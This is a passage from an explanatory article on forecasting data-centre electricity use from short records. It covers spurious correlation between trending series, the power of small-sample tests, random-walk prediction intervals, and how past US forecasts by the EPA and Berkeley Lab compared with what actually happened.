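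The permutation test is a popular way to test a correlation without formulas. It shuffles the years of one series many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a correlation as high as the real one. Shuffling destroys the trend, so the shuffled correlations are low and the real one looks unusually high. In tests on long records, this method finds a relationship between independent random walks almost every time.

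### Correlating the changes

Correlating yearly changes instead of levels avoids the problem of accumulated past shocks. The change in the logarithm of a random walk is the drift plus that year's shock, so the standard tests work again if the shocks are independent from year to year. When Granger and Newbold repeated their test on the changes in pairs of random walks, they found a relationship in 8 out of 100 pairs, compared with about three-quarters when they used levels.

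The changes don't have to be fully independent from one year to the next. Ernst and Huang (2025), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, studied series that are pulled back towards a fixed average, so that the effect of each shock fades. The correlation between two such independent series settles at zero as the record gets longer. Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025), in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths*, showed that it settles at the true value if the series are related. Growth rates plausibly behave like this, though correlation between years still reduces the effective sample size.

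The table applies this to the two series in the CSIS argument. The revenue figures come from Nvidia's accounts, with the fiscal year ending in January 2021 counted as 2020. The electricity figures come from the Energy Institute.

| Year | Nvidia revenue ($ billion) | Data-centre electricity (TWh) | Log change, revenue | Log change, electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16.7 | 411 | | |
| 2021 | 26.9 | 454 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
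| 2022 | 27.0 | 494 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 2023 | 60.9 | 578 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 2024 | 130.5 | 658 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 2025 | 215.9 | 788 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The logarithms of the levels have a correlation of 0.99. The five changes have a correlation of 0.63, with a 95% interval of −0.57 to 0.97 and a p-value of about 0.26. The data are therefore compatible with a close positive relationship between the growth rates, no relationship, or a moderately negative one.

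Even the 0.63 correlation depends on one year. In 2022 Nvidia's revenue was flat because sales of gaming cards fell, which had little to do with data centres. Without 2022, the correlation across the remaining four annual changes is 0.15.

Granger and Newbold give an example with an even larger contrast. A 1971 study used other spending and the money supply to explain consumer spending in Britain from 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes, so the equation explained none of the variation in the changes.

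### Removing the trends

A forecaster can also fit a line to each series and correlate the deviations. This suits series that follow a fixed trend, while differencing suits random walks. Using the wrong method can make the test less reliable. Fitting a line to a random walk leaves deviations that still drift for years at a time. Differencing a series with independent errors around a fixed line turns an unusually high value into a rise followed by a fall, so neighbouring changes are related. Granger and Newbold found that tests on changes in series that mix the two patterns gave false positives about twice as often as they should.

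For Nvidia's revenue and data-centre electricity, the deviations from the two lines have a correlation of 0.79. That is higher than the 0.63 for the changes, but neither is significant.

The method can work well on a longer record, such as Yule's 46 years of data. Spanos (2016), in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, removed a curved trend from each of Yule's series, then removed the dependence of each value on the previous two years. The correlation between marriages and deaths fell from 0.952 to 0.003. With only six values, fitting the curved trend would use up four, and comparing each value with the previous two years would lose the other two.

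### Comparing with simulated series

Simulation lets a forecaster test the correlation without transforming the data to suit a standard test. They estimate the average growth and typical shock of each series, generate thousands of pairs of unrelated random walks with those properties, and count how often a pair's correlation is at least as high as the correlation in the real data.

Nvidia's revenue has an average log growth of 0.51 a year with shocks of about 0.32. For electricity, the figures are 0.13 and 0.04. Unrelated series with these properties would have a correlation of roughly 0.97 over six years, only slightly below the observed 0.99.

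The answer depends on the model behind the simulation, and the forecaster has to estimate both the growth and the shocks from the same five changes. Even with a suitable threshold, the test can still miss real relationships. Xie and Zhu constructed two walks in which each shock in one completely determines the size of the shock in the other through a curved relationship. Even with unlimited data, their corrected rank tests detect this relationship only 5% of the time, the same as the false-alarm rate.

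### The price of a valid test

Six levels leave five changes. The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level is:

r(critical) = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

t is the two-sided 5% threshold from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For five pairs it is 3.18, so r has to exceed 0.88. The same threshold applies to six values with a linear trend removed, because fitting the trend uses one more degree of freedom.

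The table shows how often the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 between the yearly changes.

| Years of levels | Changes | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.88 | about 1 in 8 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.63 | about 1 in 3 |
| 21 | 20 | 0.44 | about 5 in 8 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.37 | about 4 in 5 |

A forecaster with six years of data who finds no significant correlation between annual changes has therefore learned very little. Even a true correlation of 0.8 would be significant only a little more than a third of the time. A significant estimate will be at least 0.88, so it would greatly overstate a true correlation of 0.5.

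Errors in the data make a real relationship even harder to detect. A 3% error in each year's electricity figure barely affects a correlation between levels, but it produces a typical error of about 4 percentage points in the yearly changes, which vary by only about 4 points from year to year. If half of the variation in one series of changes is error, the measured correlation will be about 0.5 when the true one is 0.7.

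### Trying several lags or several series

Chips use electricity only after they are installed, so it seems reasonable to compare this year's electricity use with last year's chip sales. The problem comes from trying several lags and reporting the best one. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* describes an old example, in which a researcher compared the marriage rate with foreign trade in England from 1861 to 1895 and found the highest correlation at a lag of about a third of a year. The book calls the method extremely useful, but it is more defensible with those 35 years of data than with six.

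Each year of lag also removes a pair. With five changes, a one-year lag leaves four pairs, and the correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant. A two-year lag leaves three pairs and raises the threshold to 0.997. A correlation of 0.9 at a two-year lag is therefore far from significant, even if it looks strong in a chart.

Trying several tests makes a chance finding more likely, as in the search for a break date. Someone who tries three measures of computing power, three electricity series and five lags has run 45 tests, and would have a 90% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level if the tests were independent. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but calculating it requires knowing everything the forecaster tried. It is better to choose one pair and one lag in advance, for a physical reason, and to report the others as checks.

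The choice of electricity series can also change the result. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) reports that total US electricity use was lower in 2023 than in 2022. By Epoch AI's estimates, quarterly sales of AI chips grew about sixfold from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023. Comparing these two series over that period could therefore show a negative correlation.

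### Correlation built in by construction

Some correlations are high because one series was calculated from the other. For example, a component model estimates electricity use by multiplying the number of chips by an assumed power per chip and assumed running hours. If those assumptions stay fixed, yearly changes in chips and electricity use have a correlation of exactly 1. This correlation is not evidence about real electricity use, because the estimate uses no metered data. Differencing or detrending the series doesn't help, since the correlation comes from the calculation itself.

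Berkeley Lab's US electricity series is calculated partly from shipments of servers and GPUs, and Epoch AI calculates its chip estimates mostly from Nvidia's revenue. A high correlation between Nvidia's revenue and Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips Nvidia sold therefore shows only that one was calculated from the other.

Dividing two series by the same quantity can also create a misleading correlation. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the example of two ratios, X₁/X₃ and X₂/X₃, whose three parts are uncorrelated. The ratios are still correlated because an unusually high X₃ lowers both. If the three parts vary by the same percentage, the correlation is about 0.5. A forecaster who divides both chip sales and electricity use by the number of AI users would introduce this kind of correlation even if chips and power were unrelated.

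A fair test needs an electricity series that isn't estimated from chip data, such as Ireland's metered data. Rediff's *US Hyperscale Data Centres Consume Electricity Equal To States* (2026) reports on a study that used satellite imagery to estimate the electricity use of each large US data centre. The total was 68 to 99 TWh, but the estimate covers only one year, and a correlation needs several. The top of the range is also 46% above the bottom, and if the error varied that much from year to year, it would hide annual growth of 17%.

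### Chips really do use power

No correlation is needed to show that chips use electricity, because each chip has a power rating and operators pay for the electricity it draws. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers account for about 60% of the electricity that modern data centres use. The rest goes to cooling, storage, networking and other equipment.

A forecaster gains little from proving that computing power and electricity use are related. A forecast depends on how much electricity a given amount of computing power uses and whether that ratio is stable, and you can't get either from a correlation. Nvidia's revenue and data-centre electricity use had a correlation of 0.99, yet electricity use per billion dollars of revenue fell from 24.6 TWh in 2020 to 3.6 TWh in 2025.

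The fitted slope is more useful than r, but it also depends on whether the forecaster uses levels or changes. A 10% increase in revenue goes with about 2.3% more electricity in the fit to levels and about 0.7% more in the fit to changes. If Nvidia's revenue stays flat for a year, the fit to levels implies that electricity use will barely change, while the fit to changes implies growth of about 9%. The second forecast makes more physical sense, because flat sales still add chips to the installed stock. Electricity use grew 9% in 2022, when revenue was flat.

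Electricity use depends more directly on the stock of installed chips than on sales, but the ratio of electricity use to installed computing power still changes over time. In Epoch AI's January data, installed computing power grew 3.5x between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025. If the two estimates cover roughly the same machines, electricity use per H100-equivalent fell by more than half. Newer chips do more work per watt, which probably explains much of the fall.

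The stock then grew another 2.6x by mid-2026. If the ratio of electricity to computing power were fixed, electricity use at AI-focused sites would also have grown 2.6x. If electricity use kept the same relationship to the stock as in the previous year, it would have grown about 36%. We can't tell which estimate is more accurate from one year's growth in each series, because estimating how stable a relationship is takes several years of data.

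The ratio of electricity use to the work that AI systems do is even less stable. The IEA reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

A relationship found in one period may also not hold in another. Buffard and Rochegonde (2025), in a report for the French institute Ifri, write that data centres' electricity use stayed at about 200 TWh a year until 2019, even though training compute had been growing rapidly since 2012. AI used too small a share of the total to change it noticeably. Buffard and Rochegonde put AI's share of world electricity at under 0.2%, compared with 1% to 1.3% for all data centres. As AI's share rises, total data-centre electricity should follow the number of AI chips more closely, so a slope estimated from 2020 to 2025 data may be too low for 2030.

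A correlation also cannot show the direction of cause and effect. More chips raise electricity demand, but a shortage of grid connections can also delay chip installation, and a fall in investment would slow both. If power became the main constraint, chip sales would start to follow the electricity supply, and the two series could stay as highly correlated as before.

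## Putting a range around an extrapolation

Forecasters can't get an electricity forecast from a correlation with chip sales, so most extend each series at its own past growth rate. The result can be wrong for three reasons. Future years bring unpredictable shocks, such as a recession or a cancelled order. The growth rate is estimated from only a handful of yearly changes, so it may be too high or too low. The model may also be wrong, because the quantity never followed it or stops following it.

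Most published ranges cover only part of the uncertainty in a forecast. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) describes ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their ranges contained the actual price. Forecasters normally report only the uncertainty about the future within their chosen model, which in this case made up only about 20% of the total variance.

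### Bands around a fitted line

The line fitted earlier to the Energy Institute's world figures for 2020 to 2025 shows how much the usual bands differ. It gives about 1,450 TWh for 2030, and the scatter around it, s, is 0.034. Under the fixed-trend model, the half-width of the 95% prediction interval on the log scale is:

half-width = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + D²/Σ(t − t̄)²)

The t multiplier is 2.78 for six values. Inside the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter in the forecast year, 1/n for the error in the line's level, and the last term for the error in its slope. D is the distance from the middle of the record to the forecast year. For 2030, D is 7.5 years and the last term is 3.2, so the error in the slope adds the most to the range.

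| Band around the fitted line | Error it allows for | 95% range for 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines 1.96s either side | Scatter in one year | 1,360 to 1,550 |
| Confidence band | Level and slope of the line | 1,220 to 1,720 |
| Prediction interval | Scatter, level and slope | 1,190 to 1,770 |

Even the widest of these ranges assumes that every deviation from the trend line is temporary. The 2025 figure was 3.7% above the line, so the fixed trend gives only 864 TWh for 2026. This implies that growth will slow from 20% to 10% only because 2025 was above the line.

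A university teaching note, *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, reports that most economists consider such ranges too optimistic. In their experience, outcomes fall outside a 95% range much more than 5% of the time, especially at long horizons.

### Deriving the range for a random walk

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond derive a range for the random walk with drift. It needs only the number of yearly changes (m), the horizon in years (h), and the standard deviation of the yearly shocks (K). Let y(T) be the logarithm of the latest value.

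1. The future value is the latest value plus h years of drift and h new shocks: y(T+h) = y(T) + h·d + (sum of h shocks).
2. The forecaster doesn't know the drift d and uses d̂, the average of the last m changes, so the forecast is y(T) + h·d̂.
3. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error: h·(d − d̂) + (sum of h shocks).
4. Each shock has variance K², and independent variances add, so the sum of h shocks has variance h·K².
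5. The average of m changes has variance K²/m. Multiplying an error by h multiplies its variance by h², so the drift contributes h²·K²/m.
6. The drift estimate depends only on past shocks and the sum only on future ones. The two parts are therefore independent, and the variance of the forecast error is K²(h + h²/m).

The forecaster also has to estimate K, from the scatter of the m changes around their average:

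K̂² = Σ(change − d̂)² / (m − 1)

If the shocks are normal, the error divided by K√(h + h²/m) has a standard normal distribution. Replacing K with K̂ adds a random quantity to the denominator, which by chance can be much too small when m is small. The ratio then follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The range on the log scale is:

y(T) + h·d̂ ± t × K̂ × √(h + h²/m)

With h = 1 and m = 5, this is the calculation behind the earlier range of 1.2x to 5.0x for next year's growth.

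Forecasting from a driver of growth instead of calendar time doesn't necessarily narrow the range. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out the error in predicting a technology's cost from its cumulative production. If production grows at a constant rate, the variance of the error is again K²(h + h²/m). It is smaller if production growth has varied a lot from year to year, because that makes the relationship easier to estimate. They assume future production is known, but a real forecaster would have to predict that too.

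### The effect of horizon and sample length

The table gives the 95% half-width for a forecast five years ahead. The last two columns convert it into the factor by which the outcome could be above or below the central forecast.

| Yearly changes (m) | Half-width, in units of K | Factor if K = 0.1 | Factor if K = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8 | 2.4x | 14x |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.9x | 6.4x |
| 20 | 5.2 | 1.7x | 4.8x |
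| Unlimited | 4.4 | 1.55x | 3.7x |

With only five changes, the half-width is twice what it would be with unlimited data. Error in the growth rate and not knowing K each widen the range by a factor of about 1.4.

A K of 0.3 is not extreme for computing hardware. Farmer and Lafond's estimates are 0.24 for the cost of transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips. Nvidia's revenue from 2020 to 2025 has a K of 0.32. Its average growth would multiply revenue by 13 in five years, with a 95% range from 0.8x to about 220x, or from $166 billion to $47 trillion. The lower end is possible. The upper end is far more than customers could pay, though the five annual changes alone can't rule it out.

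Error in the estimated growth rate accounts for h/(h + m) of the forecast variance, where h is the horizon in years and m is the number of annual changes in the data. This share reaches half when h equals m. With five changes, error in the growth rate adds more variance than future shocks do for any forecast more than five years ahead.

| Horizon (years) | Half-width, 5 changes | Share from growth-rate error | Half-width, 10 changes | Share from growth-rate error |
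|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0K | 17% | 2.4K | 9% |
| 3 | 6.1K | 38% | 4.5K | 23% |
| 5 | 8.8K | 50% | 6.2K | 33% |
| 10 | 15.2K | 67% | 10.1K | 50% |

The formula isn't useful when there are very few yearly changes to work from. The complete yearly totals for AI chip sales give only one change, which isn't enough to estimate K. A third total would give two changes, but the t multiplier would be 12.7, making the half-width at five years 53K. Even if K were only 0.1, the range would extend a factor of 200 either way.

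### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Forecasters can sometimes set the range from the errors of their past forecasts at each horizon instead of deriving it from theory. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) does this for a random-walk forecast of inflation, similar to how the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve set the ranges around their published projections. But six yearly values contain no past five-year forecasts to check. Farmer and Lafond got around this by pooling the forecast errors of many technologies, which they could do because their formula puts all the errors on one scale.

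Farmer and Lafond collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each technology, they started from every possible past year, estimated d̂ and K̂ from the previous five changes, and forecast all the later years in the record. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they tested the results against simulated data sets with the same series lengths and overlaps.

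The squared errors grew with the horizon h almost exactly in proportion to h + h²/m, but they were about twice as large as the formula predicts, far more than chance could explain.

Farmer and Lafond put this down to autocorrelation, meaning that part of one year's shock returns in the next year's change:

change(t) = d + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

Here v(t) is the new shock in year t and θ is the share that carries over. Yearly averages can produce this pattern even if the underlying costs follow a pure random walk. With a positive θ, neighbouring changes resemble each other, so their scatter understates K, and a run of good years distorts the growth rate more. In the formula, h + h²/m becomes:

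[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

At θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly all horizons, and the pooled errors fitted the t distribution within sampling error. With five changes and a five-year horizon, the expression rises from 10 to 16.3, which widens the range by a factor of 1.28, but Farmer and Lafond warn that the approximation is poor for m = 5. The hindcast errors suggest widening the range by a factor of √2 (about 1.4) instead, which is simpler and probably safer.

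The 0.63 is the weakest part of the result. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors it was supposed to explain, while the average of direct estimates from the individual series was only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. The higher figure may therefore be making up for other flaws in the model. The correction is still worth including because the excess error was real, whatever caused it, and includes the effect of breaks in trend in these histories.

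The errors shrank as the window grew from 4 to 16 changes, by roughly the amount expected if growth rates and noise were stable. This is evidence against dropping older years without a good reason.

### Applying the result to AI data

Little in the 53 series resembles AI computing. The fastest change was in DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, while chip sales have grown 2.5x a year and training compute about 5x. Only five of the technologies improved by more than a third a year, and based on the lengths of the series, they supplied 16% of the forecasts. One slow-moving series, the cost of milk in the United States over 79 years, supplied 20%. Farmer and Lafond report similar results when they give every technology equal weight or drop half of them at random. That reduces the concern about uneven weighting, but it doesn't test the formula on quantities that grow several-fold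 a year.

Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to exclude by testing for improvement over each full record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The hindcasts may therefore understate how often a promising trend fades. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slower than forecast at long horizons, though the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

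The biggest difference is that the data are unit costs, while chip sales, electricity use and training compute are quantities. A cost can keep halving for a long time without reaching a limit on supply or demand, but a growing quantity reaches one sooner. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) calculates that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then.

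Baumgärtner and Farmer also show how a cost trend can change without any shock. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. As turbines become a smaller part of the total, the overall decline slows, and they expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a constant drift. Data-centre electricity use also has parts that grow at different rates, but its fast-growing part, AI, is becoming a larger share of the total, so overall growth could speed up.

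Baumgärtner and Farmer note that simple extrapolations of cost, against time or cumulative production, have beaten several other methods on about 60 technologies, but they call the best method an open question.

### What happens if the model is wrong

The choice between a fixed trend and a random walk affects the width of the range much more than its centre. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated random walks with 100 values and fitted straight lines to them. The reported standard error of the growth rate averaged 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates varied by 0.51 points, 12 times as much. When they fitted random walks to series that followed a fixed trend, the reported error was 10 times too large.

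The mismatch is smaller in a short record but still serious. The table shows the average result of the same kind of calculation for six values and a five-year horizon.

| True process | Model used | Extra forecast error from using the wrong model | Reported error of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Fixed trend | 5% | 2.6 times too small |
| Fixed trend | Random walk | 17% | 2.2 times too large |

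If the true process is a random walk, a fitted line gives a central forecast nearly as good as the right model's, but the line's 95% range contains the outcome closer to 80% than 95% of the time. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a random walk makes somewhat larger errors and reports a range that is far too wide.

Real data can fall between a fixed trend and a random walk. Clements and Hendry fitted both models to British national income from 1870 to 1993 and forecast 25 to 100 years ahead from several starting points. The fixed-trend ranges were generally too narrow and the random-walk ranges too wide. The fixed trend was more accurate at the two longer horizons, and the random walk at the shorter ones.

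### Why a test can't settle the choice

Unit-root tests help tell the two models apart by estimating φ, the fraction of last year's deviation from the trend that carries over into this year. If φ is 1, shocks are permanent and the series has a unit root, as a random walk does. If φ is below 1, deviations fade and the series returns to its trend. The best known, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, assumes a unit root unless the data give strong evidence against it.

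Short series seldom provide that evidence. Arltová and Fedorová (2016), in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, simulated thousands of series without a unit root and counted how often five tests gave the right answer. With 25 values, the Dickey–Fuller test did best when deviations faded almost at once, and even then it was right only about 70% of the time. It was right less than half the time when more than about 30% of a deviation carried over to the next value. Two other, more elaborate tests detected the absence of a unit root less than 40% of the time at that length.

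Those series had no trend, and including a trend in the test lowers its power further. Six yearly values give five changes, from which the Dickey–Fuller test with a trend must estimate three numbers. With so little data, it will usually fail to reject its starting assumption. KPSS, another common test, starts from the opposite assumption, that the series returns to a trend. On a short record, a forecaster could easily run both tests and reject neither assumption.

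Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, makes the more basic objection that, in any finite record, some series with a unit root are practically indistinguishable from series with a fixed trend. This is because any unit-root series is the sum of a random walk and a part that returns to its trend, and the random-walk part can be arbitrarily small. He adds that even a correct test result wouldn't show which model gives better approximations in a small sample. Clements and Hendry cite simulations in which testing for a unit root first gave better forecasts than always assuming one, at least when there were no structural breaks, but that result is hard to rely on with six values.

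The choice is therefore a judgement, and the forecaster should state it next to the range. The random walk is easier to defend for electricity use, because a data centre keeps running after it opens, so an unusually busy year of construction raises consumption for years.

Judgements about the growth rate also need a range. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 AI models will have used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. They estimated that the computing power used for AI grows 6.3x a year based on training data from 2017 to 2023, and 3.4x a year based on an analysis of chip supply and spending. They gave the second estimate three times the weight of the first, which results in 4.1x a year. They say this weighting is subjective and show the results for others.

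However, their allowance for error looks too small. They vary the growth rate around 4.1x with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 90% of the values lie between about 3.3x and 4.9x. The 6.3x rate they had given a quarter of the weight is more than four standard deviations away and almost never occurs in the simulation. Over five years, growth of 6.3x a year gives nearly nine times as much computing power as 4.1x. Drawing 6.3x in a quarter of the simulations and 3.4x in the rest, instead of averaging the two rates, would have made the range reflect the disagreement between them.

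### A full forecast from six yearly values

The Energy Institute's figures can now give a random-walk range for 2030. The calculation starts with the logarithms and their yearly changes.

| Year | TWh | Logarithm | Change | Change minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 411 | 6.0186 | | |
| 2021 | 454 | 6.1181 | 0.0995 | −0.0307 |
| 2022 | 494 | 6.2025 | 0.0844 | −0.0457 |
| 2023 | 578 | 6.3596 | 0.1570 | 0.0269 |
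| 2024 | 658 | 6.4892 | 0.1296 | −0.0005 |
| 2025 | 788 | 6.6695 | 0.1803 | 0.0501 |

1. The average change is (6.6695 − 6.0186)/5 = 0.1302, or growth of 13.9% a year.
2. The squared deviations in the last column add up to 0.00627. Dividing by m − 1 = 4 and taking the square root gives K̂ = 0.0396.
3. The central forecast for 2030 is 6.6695 + 5 × 0.1302 = 7.3204, which is 1,511 TWh.
4. With h = 5 and m = 5, √(h + h²/m) = √10 = 3.162. Multiplying by K̂ gives a typical forecast error of 0.125.
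5. The t multiplier for four degrees of freedom is 2.776, so the 95% half-width is 0.3475.
6. Converting 7.3204 − 0.3475 and 7.3204 + 0.3475 back from logarithms gives 1,067 and 2,139 TWh.
7. Widening the half-width by √2 for autocorrelation gives 0.491, and the range becomes 924 to 2,470 TWh.

A reasonable estimate to report is about 1,500 TWh, with a 95% range of 900 to 2,500 TWh, which implies growth of 3% to 26% a year. Before rounding, the range is equivalent to a constant load of 105 to 282 GW. Its top is 2.7 times its bottom, compared with 1.5 times for the fixed-trend prediction interval on the same six numbers.

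The range is symmetrical in logarithms, so it is lopsided in TWh. Chatfield points out that the limits keep their 95% coverage after conversion back to TWh. The central figure is a median, so the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower. The average outcome would be somewhat higher than the median.

A planner may find such a wide range hard to use. Chatfield reports a suggestion to give 50% ranges instead, because outliers and wrong assumptions distort them less. For 2030, the 50% range would be about 1,330 to 1,720 TWh. Chatfield dislikes the idea because the outcome is as likely to fall outside a 50% range as inside it. Giving both ranges, clearly labeled, seems better than choosing one.

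The formula also does not account for error in the latest value. Starting from the IEA's lower figure for 2025, with the same growth and noise, would move the range to 570–1,520 TWh.

A 95% range for 2030 applies only to that year. Chatfield notes that over several years, the chance of use falling outside the 95% range in at least one of them is higher than 5%.

The 2026 figure will be the first check on the forecast. Without the autocorrelation correction, the 95% range for that year is 796 to 1,012 TWh, or growth of between 1% and 28%. Anything from almost no growth to the fastest growth in the series would fit the forecast, so one more year of data is unlikely to show that it was wrong.

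## Comparing electricity forecasts with what happened

US government researchers have been forecasting the country's data-centre electricity use since 2007, each time from a short record. Their 2007 forecast was far too high, and their 2016 forecast was too low. The estimates of actual use also come from models.

### The 2007 forecast

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in a 2007 report to Congress that the country's data centres used about 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. The EPA used a component model covering servers, disk drives and network ports, with an overhead for cooling and power equipment.

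EPA made two baseline projections to 2011. The "historical trends" projection continued the growth of 2000 to 2006, when electricity use doubled. That is growth of about 12% a year, which would lead to at least 109 TWh in 2011. The "current efficiency trends" projection combined industry forecasts of equipment shipments with recent improvements in efficiency, and gave more than 100 TWh. EPA stopped at 2011 because the shipment forecasts covered only five years. It calculated that the extra demand would require about 10 more power plants.

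Growth in data center electricity use instead slowed after 2005. Koomey (2011), in *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*, estimated that use grew by about 36% in the United States and 56% worldwide between 2005 and 2010. Use had doubled both in the United States and worldwide in the previous five years.

Berkeley Lab (2016) later lowered the estimate of US growth from 2005 to 2010 to 24%. It also estimated that electricity use grew only 4% from 2010 to 2014, reaching 70 TWh. These estimates imply 54 TWh in 2005 and 68 TWh in 2011, so EPA's forecast of more than 100 TWh for 2011 was at least 47% too high. About a fifth of that error, on a log scale, came from EPA's starting point of 61 TWh in 2006, compared with about 57 TWh in the later series. The rest came from forecasting too much growth.

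Koomey says the main reason was that companies installed fewer servers than EPA predicted, and that the efficiency improvements EPA had anticipated mattered less. According to the summary of Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, which Koomey quotes in *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*, server shipments grew 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, 5% a year from 2005 to 2010, and 3% a year after that. At 15% a year, annual shipments double in five years, but at 5% they grow only 28%.

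Berkeley Lab's researchers give two reasons for the slowdown in server shipments between 2005 and 2010. Shipments fell in 2009, probably because of the recession, and companies adopted virtualisation software, which lets one server do the work of several. Sarah Smith, one of the researchers, described companies replacing five servers that each ran at about 10% of capacity with one running closer to 50%.

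Virtualisation blurs Koomey's distinction between fewer servers and better efficiency, because consolidating work onto fewer machines is itself an efficiency measure. EPA included virtualisation in its scenarios. In its "improved operation" scenario, companies would save 23 TWh in 2011 compared with current trends, and in its "best practice" scenario, use would fall below the 2006 level. Actual use was between these two scenarios, but EPA had presented the lower scenarios as what companies could achieve with more effort, not as what it expected.

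### The 2016 forecast

By 2016, annual data showed rapid growth followed by a plateau. In its central scenario, Berkeley Lab assumed that server shipments would keep growing 3% a year and projected that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014. Its three other scenarios assumed greater efficiency and were 10%, 25% and 40% lower, with the lowest at about 44 TWh. No scenario had faster growth than the central one. Arman Shehabi, a lead author, said at the time that many people still believed electricity use was doubling every five years.

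In the next full report, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that electricity use stayed at about 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016, then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Growth was about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Their estimates for 2018, 2019 and 2020 are higher than any of the 2016 scenarios.

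If electricity use had grown at a constant percentage rate from 2018 to 2023, it would have been 106 TWh in 2020. Growth was speeding up, so the true figure was probably lower, between 76 and 106 TWh. Comparing this with the forecast of 73 TWh understates the error, because Shehabi and colleagues lowered the starting figure for 2014 from 70 to about 60 TWh. Applying the forecast growth of 4% to 60 TWh gives 62 TWh, and actual use was between 20% and 70% above that.

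Part of the correction to the 2014 figure concerned the largest servers. The 2016 team had estimated their power draw by extending an annual percentage increase over a very long period, but Shehabi and colleagues found that no manufacturer had since shipped servers that used so much power. An estimate built up from individual devices can therefore still contain an extrapolation, which in this case raised the total noticeably.

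Shehabi and colleagues attribute the failed forecast to the rise of AI, which the 2016 scenarios did not include. AI is the main new factor, since servers with GPUs used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. But conventional servers' use also doubled, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023, which was roughly two-fifths of the growth in server electricity.

AI also accounts for less of the error in the early years. Total use rose by about 16 TWh between 2016 and 2018, and GPU servers used under 2 TWh in 2017. Most of the early increase probably came from conventional servers, whose numbers started growing again that year. So the forecast would have been too low for 2018 even without the AI boom, though by much less than it was for 2023.

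### Which misses came from extrapolation

EPA's "historical trends" projection was wrong only because it assumed that growth of about 12% a year would continue, but growth fell to about 4%.

The "current efficiency trends" projection and Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast failed mainly because they used the wrong number of servers. With the right number, the method each used would have given a reasonable answer. EPA's shipment forecasts were too high, and Berkeley Lab's model did not include a large category of AI servers alongside conventional ones.

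The two kinds of failure overlap, because a shipment forecast can be an extrapolation too. Berkeley Lab expected the 3% growth in shipments since 2010 to continue until 2020. Its component model calculated electricity use from that assumption in a physically sensible way, but the result still continued the plateau. The model had moved the extrapolation to an earlier step in the calculation, from electricity use to server shipments.

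Of the events behind the misses, a recession is close to the kind of shock that a random walk allows for, but virtualisation and GPU servers changed the growth rate for years. A random walk's prediction interval reflects that kind of change only through a larger estimate of the noise, and only if the record already contains a similar change.

In 2016, simply extrapolating average past growth would have predicted electricity use in 2020 better than Berkeley Lab's detailed model did. Berkeley Lab's figures for 2000 to 2014 show average growth of 6.6% a year, which would give a 47% increase by 2020 if it continued for six years. Berkeley Lab projected an increase of 4%, and the actual increase was between 27% and 77%. The extrapolation would have done better partly by luck, because the 6.6% averages a period of fast growth with a period of little growth, and electricity use grew at about that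 rate in hardly any single year.

### Testing the prediction interval on past data

A fairer test of extrapolation is whether the outcome fell within the range that the random-walk formula would have given.

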